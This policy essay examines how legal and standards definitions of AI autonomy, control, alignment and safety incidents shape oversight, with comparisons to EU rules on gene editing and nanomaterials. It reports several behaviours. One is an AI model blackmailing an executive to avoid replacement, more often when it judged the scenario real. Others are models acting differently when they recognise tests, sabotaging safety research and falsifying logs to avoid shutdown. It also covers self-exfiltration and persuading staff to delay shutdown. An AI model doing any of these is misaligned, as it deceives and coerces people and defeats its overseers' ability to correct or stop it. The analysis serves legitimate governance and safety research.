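A ferry that crosses a harbour by itself could be autonomous under ISO's 2022 ship vocabulary but only automated under ISO/IEC 22989, published the same year. An AI developer who reads "autonomous" in a maritime contract may therefore misunderstand what the customer wants.

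Even the ISO/IEC definition doesn't cover the usual alignment problem, because it concerns a system that can *change* its goal. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal in training and then kept it, so it was misaligned without being autonomous in this sense. A system could also be autonomous without being misaligned, if it revised its goals only in ways its developers would approve of. The vocabulary separates supervision from goals but has no term for a system whose goal was wrong from the start.

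The term "control" causes similar trouble. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is a technical specification for designers who want people to be able to intervene in an AI system. It uses a definition from systems engineering, in which control means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any mismatch. It also defines a "control point", such as a switch, where a person or another outside agent can intervene, and a "transfer of control" from one controller to another.

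These terms work well for a machine that sometimes fails but doesn't try to defeat its operator. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a payment page. The agent repairs it correctly but also copies a password it wasn't supposed to use. If the programmer checks only the repair, they will see the expected output and find nothing to correct. But the specification also treats a system's internal parameters as part of its state, so an engineer could use it to justify monitoring the agent's actions and internal workings as well as its answers.

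Alignment researchers use "AI control" more narrowly, to mean safeguards that should work even if a model deliberately tries to get around them. To test these safeguards, an evaluator might have one model try to hide a flaw in its code while a second model and a human reviewer try to catch it. A company could satisfy the ordinary engineering definition by installing an off switch, but a researcher would want to know whether the model could disable the switch or persuade someone not to use it.

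### Behaviour in tests and in use

In June 2025, Anthropic's researchers published an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where its output described the situation as real, compared with 6.5% where its output described it as a test.

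Both figures come from a test scenario that the researchers built to offer few good options, so neither shows how often the model would blackmail someone in real use. But the gap between them shows why a low rate of bad behaviour in a test can mislead if the model can tell it is being tested. The same problem affects the results of o3's anti-deception training. OpenAI and Apollo found that the trained model recognised tests more often, and that recognising them made it less deceptive. Part of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore be due to better recognition of tests.

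ISO/IEC 22989 already distinguishes data used for testing from data that a system meets in operation. Test data have to be separate from the training data, because a model that has already seen the answers will get a score that overstates its ability. This separation guards against memorised answers, but not against a model that changes its behaviour because it recognises a test. Even if all the emails in Anthropic's experiment were new to Claude, the model could still have noticed that the story looked staged.

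The EU's code of practice deals with the problem more directly. Under the code, developers should reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately performing badly. This is difficult because a perfect imitation of ordinary use may require real customers and real systems. But the problem is identified in an official text, so a regulator can ask a developer what it did about it.

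SB 53 makes a different distinction, between tests and use. Developers don't have to report deception that occurs in an "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, a researcher who provoked deception might create a reportable incident, and companies would have a reason to run fewer demanding tests. But such tests provide much of the best evidence about deception, and the exception leaves that evidence outside the duty to report. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a frontier model, but experimental results from an unreleased model may reach the public only if the company chooses to publish them.

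### Released models and models kept inside

Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model in January, uses it to write code and run experiments, and starts selling access to it in June. In those five months, the model may be helping to build its successor. A model that sabotaged safety research, as the one in MacDiarmid's study did, could do damage before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

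Product law usually applies once a product is sold or otherwise supplied. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time. A recital exempts models used for purely internal processes under certain conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties by themselves, and the Act's binding definition of a provider refers to someone who places a model on the market. It is therefore still unclear whether the duties cover a powerful model that only its developer uses.

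California's legislators dealt with internal use openly. In State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so the duty to publish a report on a new model doesn't begin while the model stays inside the company. But the law adds separate duties for frontier developers above its revenue threshold:

- They must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
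- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

The public can't read those summaries. Earlier versions of the bill would have required companies to publicly disclose their internal-use assessments, but legislators removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send summaries, but they must report critical safety incidents.

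The law also requires the state's incident form to record whether an incident was associated with internal use. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on incidents. If the report separates internal incidents from the rest, Californians may be able to see how often internal incidents happen without learning which company was involved. California's law therefore plainly distinguishes between released and internal models, and legislators knowingly chose to give the public less information about internal ones.

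### How laws describe deception and loss of control

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, death or injury after loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

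Unlike other incidents, deception can count even if nobody gets hurt. A developer must file a report if one of its frontier models deceives it to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer, provided the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it.

This is close to what alignment researchers mean by deception, and it applies in the state where several of the largest AI companies are based. A few invented cases involving a coding agent show its limits more clearly.

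| What the agent does | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| Falsifies its logs so that its developer won't stop a dangerous process | Yes, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Does the same in a test designed to provoke deception | No |
| Lies to a customer but not to its developer | Not as deception under this definition |
| Breaks into another company's network and causes $20 million of damage, with no injuries | Probably not, unless it also deceived its developer |
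| Falsifies its logs, but took only 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train | No; the law only encourages a report |

The last row could matter a lot. California's definition of deception may be good, but it applies only to models that meet the law's definition of a frontier model, which has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below that threshold. If one of those models deceived Anthropic in exactly the way the law describes, California would not require a report.

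The fourth row resembles a problem California has already faced. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reported in September that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the narrower approach a mistake. Later that month, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight.

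SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developers' control, so legislators did not create the gap for lack of a term for a model acting on its own. According to the Assembly analysis, they narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, again to answer opponents. They understood the difference between a near miss and a disaster, and chose to require fewer reports of near misses.

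New York's legislators initially chose a broader definition. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the event gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording doesn't require a victim or a deceived developer, so it would have covered a wider range of near misses. The state amended the Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. According to AEI, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois address incident reporting.

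US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would define "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior", and make developers of advanced systems take part in a federal testing programme. It is only a bill, so it doesn't yet require anyone to test for either.

These texts also differ on loss of control. SB 53 uses the phrase without defining it, while the EU's code describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If a model copies itself to an outside server and keeps running after its developer switches off the original, that would count under either text. It is less clear whether a model that persuades its developer's staff to postpone a shutdown would count. The staff could still switch it off, but they might not be able to do so reliably if the model was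 good enough at persuading them not to.

### Did the wording change what researchers did?

The OECD adopted its first definition of an AI system, which included the phrase "human-defined objectives", on 22 May 2019. Two weeks later, Evan Hubinger and colleagues posted *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper about models that search for ways to achieve a goal of their own. They used "inner alignment" for the problem of matching that goal to the training objective, and "deceptive alignment" for the case where a model behaves well during training to avoid having its goal changed.

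Given the timing, the OECD's wording is very unlikely to have helped or hindered the paper. The paper's later influence shows that researchers could name a problem missing from official vocabularies, and that others would adopt the terms without waiting for a standards committee. The experiments with CoinRun, o3 and Claude are also strong evidence that standard definitions did not control what people could study.

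Companies' own categories are a stricter test because they influence what a company measures before a release. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023 didn't cover scheming, in which a model secretly works towards goals that its developers don't share. Apollo still tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming, and OpenAI included the results in the report released with the model. The missing category didn't prevent such tests, though it may have delayed them.

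Governments have also funded alignment research without an international standard definition of it. Britain's AI Security Institute announced an alignment fund of about £15 million in July 2025. Officials may not have created some grants because they couldn't fit alignment into a familiar category, but there is no record of this. The evidence therefore doesn't support a strong claim that official definitions reduced funding.

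Evaluation is a less clear-cut case. If a law requires tests of dangerous capabilities and says little about propensities, a company with limited staff may do the required tests first. A definition could plausibly change research priorities this way, but showing that it has would take evidence from budgets or staffing, such as a company moving evaluators from propensity tests to capability tests. The EU's code works against this effect by naming both capabilities and propensities.

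The effect on legal duties is much easier to show. Because of SB 53's wording, a California company has to report some kinds of deception within 15 days but can keep quiet about other serious events. Still, the law should be judged against the likely alternative in 2025, which was no state reporting duty at all, since Newsom had vetoed the tougher bill in 2024. SB 53 was an improvement on that. A version that kept the broader incident categories would have been better, though Newsom might have vetoed it too.

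Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect the rest of the United States and other countries. If other states copy California's incident definition, they will also copy its exclusions. The state's yearly review covers the terms that determine which models and developers fall under the law, but SB 53 doesn't list "critical safety incident" among the definitions to review.

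### Should alignment terms have official definitions?

Alignment researchers haven't settled their own vocabulary. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, point out that "alignment" can mean alignment with a particular user or with the values of society. For example, a chatbot that follows a lender's instructions to sell expensive loans to people who can't afford them is aligned with the lender but not with society. If a law required "aligned" AI without choosing between these meanings, the lender and a consumer regulator could both claim to be following it.

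They find the same problem with "control", which some people use for the general task of steering AI systems and others for specific safeguards. For more examples, Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas that collected 101 definitions of 69 terms related to advanced AI.

Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank projects that might improve AI security. A standard taxonomy came ninth for cost-effectiveness but didn't make the top ten for importance. The experts apparently thought that clearer terms would be cheap and useful, but that confusion over words wasn't one of the field's biggest problems. The ranking came from only 21 people, 14 who scored projects at a workshop and seven who judged how hard each would be. It also concerned security, which overlaps with alignment but includes many other subjects, such as protecting models from theft.

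NIST has been more confident. Its plan for AI standards, AI 100-5, includes terminology and methods of measurement among the subjects it describes as "urgently needed and ready for standardization" (quoted in Pistillo). But not every term is necessarily ready, since it is easier to agree on a word for test data than on what would count as a model having a goal of its own.

Pistillo wants standards bodies to define "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous. For example, a model probably couldn't hide a plan from its developers unless it could recognise that they were monitoring it. Companies could test for that skill and add safeguards before the more dangerous ability appeared. Shared definitions would let outsiders compare companies, whose current thresholds often use vague phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance".

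This would make tests more precise, but it would standardise only capability, not propensity. A model could have every skill needed for scheming and never scheme, so laboratories would still need a separate account of what the model tends to do with those skills.

The best argument for early standard terms is that legislators will copy a definition whether or not researchers have agreed on it. They took much of the definition of "AI system" from the OECD, including ambiguities that later caused trouble. ISO and IEC are already preparing an official description of alignment. In 2025, they put a draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 to a vote among national standards bodies. It describes AI alignment as the effort to ensure that a system's "use and outcomes are aligned with the values and expectations of humans". The vote closed that November, and the European edition is due in March 2027.

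A focus on use and outcomes blurs several of the distinctions discussed here. If a criminal uses an obedient chatbot to commit fraud, the *use* conflicts with human values, although the chatbot has no unwanted goal. If a model behaves well only because it recognises that someone is watching, its *outcomes* may be fine until the monitoring stops. The draft also describes "safety alignment" as putting safeguards into a system and its use, so a filter that blocks offensive words would count, even though it leaves the model's goals unchanged.

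The draft's description may be broad because it was meant for readers who care about social effects, and it appears in the vocabulary's discussion of societal impact, not in its list of formal definitions. That placement reduces the risk, but a legislator looking for an official meaning of "alignment" may not notice where the sentence appears.

Gekker and colleagues also warn that standardising too early can suppress useful differences of approach. Some disputes over terms are really disputes about the subject. One researcher might call a model aligned because its behaviour is reliably good, while another refuses to do so without evidence about its goals. A committee vote wouldn't show which of them has the better theory, but it could make the losing side's work harder to describe in grant applications and safety reports.

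Terms for observable events are better candidates for early standards. Investigators can agree on whether an agent deleted a log, used a password without permission or gave a false account of its actions, even if they disagree about why. "Inner alignment" is a poor candidate for now, because nobody has a reliable test for the goal inside a large model. SB 53 falls between these cases. An investigator can usually establish that a model gave its developer false information, but showing that it did so "to subvert" monitoring requires judging what the model was trying to achieve.

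## How can a definition be fixed without being frozen?

A committee that delays defining a term such as "alignment" leaves regulators and companies without an official definition, but one that rushes may produce a bad definition that stays in use until somebody changes it. This is Collingridge's dilemma again. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off.

Suppose a legislature can define a term now or wait three years. A definition is worth 2 units a year because people can start applying a rule, so defining now gains 6 units. There is a one-in-two chance that the early definition is wrong. If it is, it does 3 units of harm a year until the legislature revises it after *T* years, and switching to the new wording costs another 4 units. The expected gain from defining now is:

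2 × 3 − ½ × (3*T* + 4) = 4 − 1.5*T*

The definition has a net benefit only if the legislature revises it within about 2.7 years. Revising it after one year gives a net gain of 2.5 units, while revising it after ten years gives a net loss of 11 units.

The model assumes that even a wrong definition brings the 2 units a year, that switching costs the same whenever it happens, and that somebody notices the error. Above all, it assumes that waiting three years reveals the right definition. The answer changes a lot if one of these assumptions fails.

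| Assumption | Defining now pays if revision comes within |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.7 years |
| Waiting only halves the chance of error, to one in four | 6.7 years |
| Waiting teaches nobody anything | Any period |
| Switching costs 1 unit more for each year the definition is in force | 2 years |
| Nobody notices the error | Never pays |

If the legislature learns nothing by waiting, the later definition is just as likely to be wrong and takes just as long to correct, so the legislature has given up 6 units for no benefit.

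In the basic version, if the right definition becomes known after three years whatever the legislature does, the legislature can't revise before then, and defining now loses half a unit. Defining early is therefore better than waiting only if using a definition reveals its faults sooner. It often will, because real cases expose bad wording, but not if the only data available are already sorted by the definition.

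### Gene editing and a definition from 2001

The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) covers organisms whose genetic material has changed in a way that doesn't occur naturally. Anyone who wants to sell one needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment and must label and trace the product. The directive exempts some forms of mutagenesis, which alters a plant's genes without inserting foreign DNA. Breeders had long done this with chemicals or radiation, which cause mutations at random. The gene-editing technique CRISPR, which emerged in 2012, lets them change the plant's DNA at a chosen place.

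A French farmers' union and eight other associations argued in court that the exemption shouldn't cover the newer techniques, and in July 2018 the EU's highest court agreed. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), all mutagenesis produces GMOs, but the directive's obligations don't apply to techniques with a long safety record. The judges reasoned that the newer techniques might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes and could produce new varieties far faster than the old methods, so exempting them would defeat the directive's aim of preventing harm.

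Johnathan Napier, a crop scientist quoted in SCI's *Shock ruling on gene editing*, pointed out that a plant with one edited mutation has to comply with rules that exempt plants in which chemicals may cause thousands or even millions of mutations. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist, photographed his gene-edited cabbage before and after the ruling. "It's still the same plant," he said, and wondered whether he now had to remove it (EU Law Analysis, 2018).

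The ruling offers direct evidence that the scope of a definition can affect research. *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques* (Jorasch, 2020) reports a survey of 62 plant-breeding companies. After the ruling, about 40% of the small and medium-sized firms and 33% of the large ones had stopped or reduced their research on the new techniques. But about half of the small and medium-sized firms had kept at least some projects at the same level, partly because they could still use gene editing to learn what a gene does without selling an edited plant.

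There are reasons for some caution about these figures. Jorasch works for Euroseeds, the seed industry's European association, which ran the survey to supply evidence for a Commission study that might lead to looser rules. Only about six of the companies were large, so "33%" means roughly two firms. The companies also objected to the cost and length of the approval process, and a definition that carried lighter duties would have deterred them less.

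Enforcement was difficult too. An edited plant can have exactly the same DNA as one that mutated naturally, and then no laboratory test can tell them apart. An inspector would have to know how the breeder made the plant, much as an inspector of a self-driving car would have to know what its manufacturer intended.

### The replacement rules

The European Commission proposed new rules for gene-edited plants in July 2023, and the Parliament and the Council adopted them on 17 June 2026. The rules entered into force on 16 July but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the Commission. Until then, the plants remain under the old GMO rules.

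The new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), keeps the 2001 definition and divides certain edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, as judged by limits on the number and size of the genetic changes. Once an authority has verified that a plant qualifies, it counts as a conventional plant under most rules. Category 2 covers the rest, which still need authorisation as GMOs.

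The Parliament was only partly right to describe this as regulating plants by what they "finally look like genetically and not how they were made", in a press release copied in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. An edited plant designed to tolerate a weedkiller can't enter category 1, because farmers who misuse such crops can end up with resistant weeds. According to the law's preamble, this can happen whatever the breeding technique, yet a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance faces no such restriction under these rules.

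By the model's standard, the EU took far too long to revise its definition. It adopted the revision 25 years after the original definition and about 14 years after CRISPR emerged. But legislators had little reason to delay the original definition in 2001, because by 2004 they would still have known nothing about a technique invented in 2012. They lacked a quick way to change the exemption later. The Commission's 2023 proposal alone took almost three years to become law, longer than the model's limit of 2.7 years for the whole revision.

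The case also casts doubt on the model's idea of a "right" definition. Agence Europe's *ECJ says EU rules apply to new GMOs* reported that environmental groups welcomed the 2018 judgment. On the day of the 2026 vote, critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said the Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. These critics don't think the EU has corrected an error. More research might settle how risky edited plants are, but people would still disagree about how much precaution to take and whether shoppers have a right to know how a plant was bred.

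### A review that came seven years late

The EU tried building a review into its definition of a nanomaterial, a material made up largely of extremely small particles. Such particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, so they may need separate safety tests. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) classed a material as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles measured between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in at least one dimension.

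The Commission counted particles instead of weighing them because a few large grains can outweigh a huge number of small ones. A grain one millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion particles of 100 nanometres. In a mixture of the two, the grain would make up half the weight, but virtually every particle would be nanoscale.

The drafters acknowledged that no scientific evidence supported the 100-nanometre limit, which people used by general consensus. Scientific advisers had suggested a threshold of 0.15% of particles, but the Commission chose 50% because so many ordinary materials would have met the lower threshold. It promised to review the definition by December 2014, particularly the 50% threshold.

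Officials started work on time, and the European Commission's scientists published three reports in 2014 and 2015. But the Commission did not consult on specific changes until 2021, and it adopted the *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) seven and a half years after its deadline.

The delay also held up work on other definitions. The EU already had separate definitions of nanomaterials for food and cosmetics, and officials in both sectors had begun considering how to align them with the 2011 text. When the review began, they decided to wait for the result. The European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) acknowledges that the prospect of changes slowed the definition's spread, though it attributes most of the delay to other causes, such as the timetables of the laws concerned.

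Even so, the Commission changed little in the nanomaterial definition. It limited the definition to solid particles, replaced a list of named carbon materials with general descriptions of their shapes, and kept both the 100-nanometre limit and the 50% threshold. The old definition had worked for a variety of materials under laws on biocides, chemicals and medical devices. It was mostly serviceable, so the late review probably did less damage than in the GMO case.

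### Scheduled reviews

The nanomaterial review had a deadline but no consequence for missing it. A legislature could instead make a definition expire unless someone renews it. That would pressure officials to act, but if they missed the deadline, companies might have no definition to follow.

California's SB 53 takes a milder approach, requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. An obvious subject for the department's first report is that some leading models fall below the law's computing threshold.

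The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them. If the department spotted a problem after a year and legislators took another fifteen months, the process would take two and a quarter years, just inside the model's limit. The real limit could be much shorter or longer, but under the model's limit, a yearly review leaves little room for a slow legislature.

Each review also gives interested parties another chance to lobby. The Commission received 137 responses to its 2021 consultation on nanomaterials, including 74 from companies and trade associations and eight from non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The NGOs objected most strongly to fixing the threshold at 50%, but the Commission did so. It gave practical reasons to do with measurement and consistency, so the larger number of industry responses may not have decided the outcome. But a company with permanent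 legal staff can take part every year more easily than a small charity can.

Frequent reviews can also make people reluctant to rely on a definition. Another state that wanted to copy California's wording might wait for the next report, as the food and cosmetics officials did in Europe.

### Delegated powers

A legislature can avoid part of the delay in updating a definition by letting an agency change the details. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can amend the computing threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk through a delegated act. The amendment takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. This is much quicker than passing a new law, though the Commission still has to prepare and consult on the change.

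EU treaties limit this power by reserving the essential elements of a law for legislators, and the AI Act doesn't let the Commission use it to rewrite the definition of an AI system. The Commission can only issue guidelines on how to interpret that definition.

The new law on gene-edited plants shows how legislators can restrain such a power. The Commission may change the criteria for category 1, but it must publish a scientific report with an up-to-date literature review. The report must show that the old criteria no longer match what happens in nature or conventional breeding, and that plants meeting the new ones would carry similar risks to conventional plants. These requirements make it harder for officials to move the boundary just to please breeders or their opponents. They also slow changes down, and they don't help if the problem is something other than outdated science.

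Legal uncertainty is the main drawback for companies. Suppose a developer plans a model that will take 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just below the European threshold. If the Commission lowers the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ halfway through training, the developer may have to prepare documents and tests it hadn't planned for. A notice period would help the developer, but new models could escape the rules until it ended.

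A power to adapt a definition also has no effect if nobody uses it. The 2011 nanomaterial definition let individual laws set a threshold between 1% and 50% where health, safety, the environment or competitiveness justified it. No EU law did so, and the Commission deleted the option in 2022. A single threshold was easier to measure and gave a material the same status under different laws.

### Functional wording

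Drafters can make a definition last longer by describing what something does instead of how it works. The EU did this when it replaced its list of AI techniques with a test of whether a system performs inference. The test can cover new techniques without an amendment, but it is still unclear whether regression counts as AI.

The GMO directive shows the same trade-off over a longer period. Its wording about changes that don't occur naturally was broad enough to cover CRISPR, which was invented eleven years later. But breeders spent the six years between CRISPR's arrival and the judgment unsure whether their plants were exempt, and most plant scientists had expected a different answer, according to SCI. The broad wording left the decision about gene editing to judges, who could interpret the directive but couldn't create a new category with lighter duties, as legislators eventually did.

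The nanomaterial drafters chose a definition based on particle count rather than on the "novel properties" that make nanomaterials useful and possibly dangerous. They rejected concepts like novelty because they might be hard to enforce and might change over time, as a property that was novel in 2011 became ordinary. With a particle count, a laboratory can at least give a yes-or-no answer, even if the line at 50% is arbitrary.

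### Separate definitions for separate risks

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023) that laws shouldn't base their scope on the term "artificial intelligence". He says a legal definition should avoid covering too much or too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. He finds that existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements.

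His alternative is for lawmakers to start from the risk they want to reduce, then define its main sources. These can be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as acting on the physical world. A law about wrongful arrests might cover facial recognition by the police, whatever software they use. A law about systems that find harmful ways to earn a reward might cover reinforcement learning in any application.

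The AI Act already partly follows Schuett's approach, since most of its strict duties apply only to listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring. But a system must first meet the Act's general definition of AI. Adopting his approach fully would remove that step, along with the argument over whether regression counts as AI.

Schuett's approach is less convincing when it relies on technical methods, because a named method can go out of date, which was also a risk with the Commission's 2021 list. Definitions based on capabilities stay current longer but need reliable tests. The approach also requires lawmakers to identify each risk in advance. A general-purpose model has so many uses that a list of risky ones will probably miss some, and a developer could then follow every rule while nobody checks the use that causes harm.

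Separate definitions can also conflict. The EU's general definition of nanomaterials includes natural ones, but its cosmetics law covers only intentionally manufactured ones. A natural mineral powder could therefore be a nanomaterial under one and not the other, and a company selling it to several industries would have to track the difference. The Commission wanted a common definition largely to avoid this kind of duplication. Even so, it accepts that materials below the 50% threshold may need special safety checks, and the EU's food safety authority has written guidance for them. The common definition works partly because regulators don't treat it as a complete list of what could be dangerous.

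### Rules about outcomes

Lawmakers can sometimes leave the technology undefined and regulate its results. Britain's self-driving law does this in part by requiring that a car can drive safely and legally. A similar rule for software might make a company responsible if its product deletes a customer's records without permission. An investigator could apply this rule without deciding whether the product was an AI agent or how autonomous it was.

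Such a rule doesn't go out of date when engineers change their methods, but it gives companies less guidance about which precautions are enough. It works best when the harm is visible, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for. If a start-up with $5 million in assets causes $1 billion of damage, a lawsuit can recover only half a per cent of the loss from those assets. To prevent irreversible harm, regulators have to act before release. They need either a test that predicts the outcome, which nobody yet has for a large model's learned goals, or a definition of which products to examine first.

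Rules based on outcomes can catch what a technical definition misses. Under the EU's new plant law, a gene-edited tomato in category 1 will be exempt from the GMO rules. But if the edit significantly changes the tomato's composition in a way that affects its nutritional value, how the body processes it or its level of undesirable substances, it will count as a "novel food" and need a risk assessment under a separate law. This gives regulators another chance to examine the tomato before anyone can sell it as food, in case category 1's limits on genetic changes are too generous.
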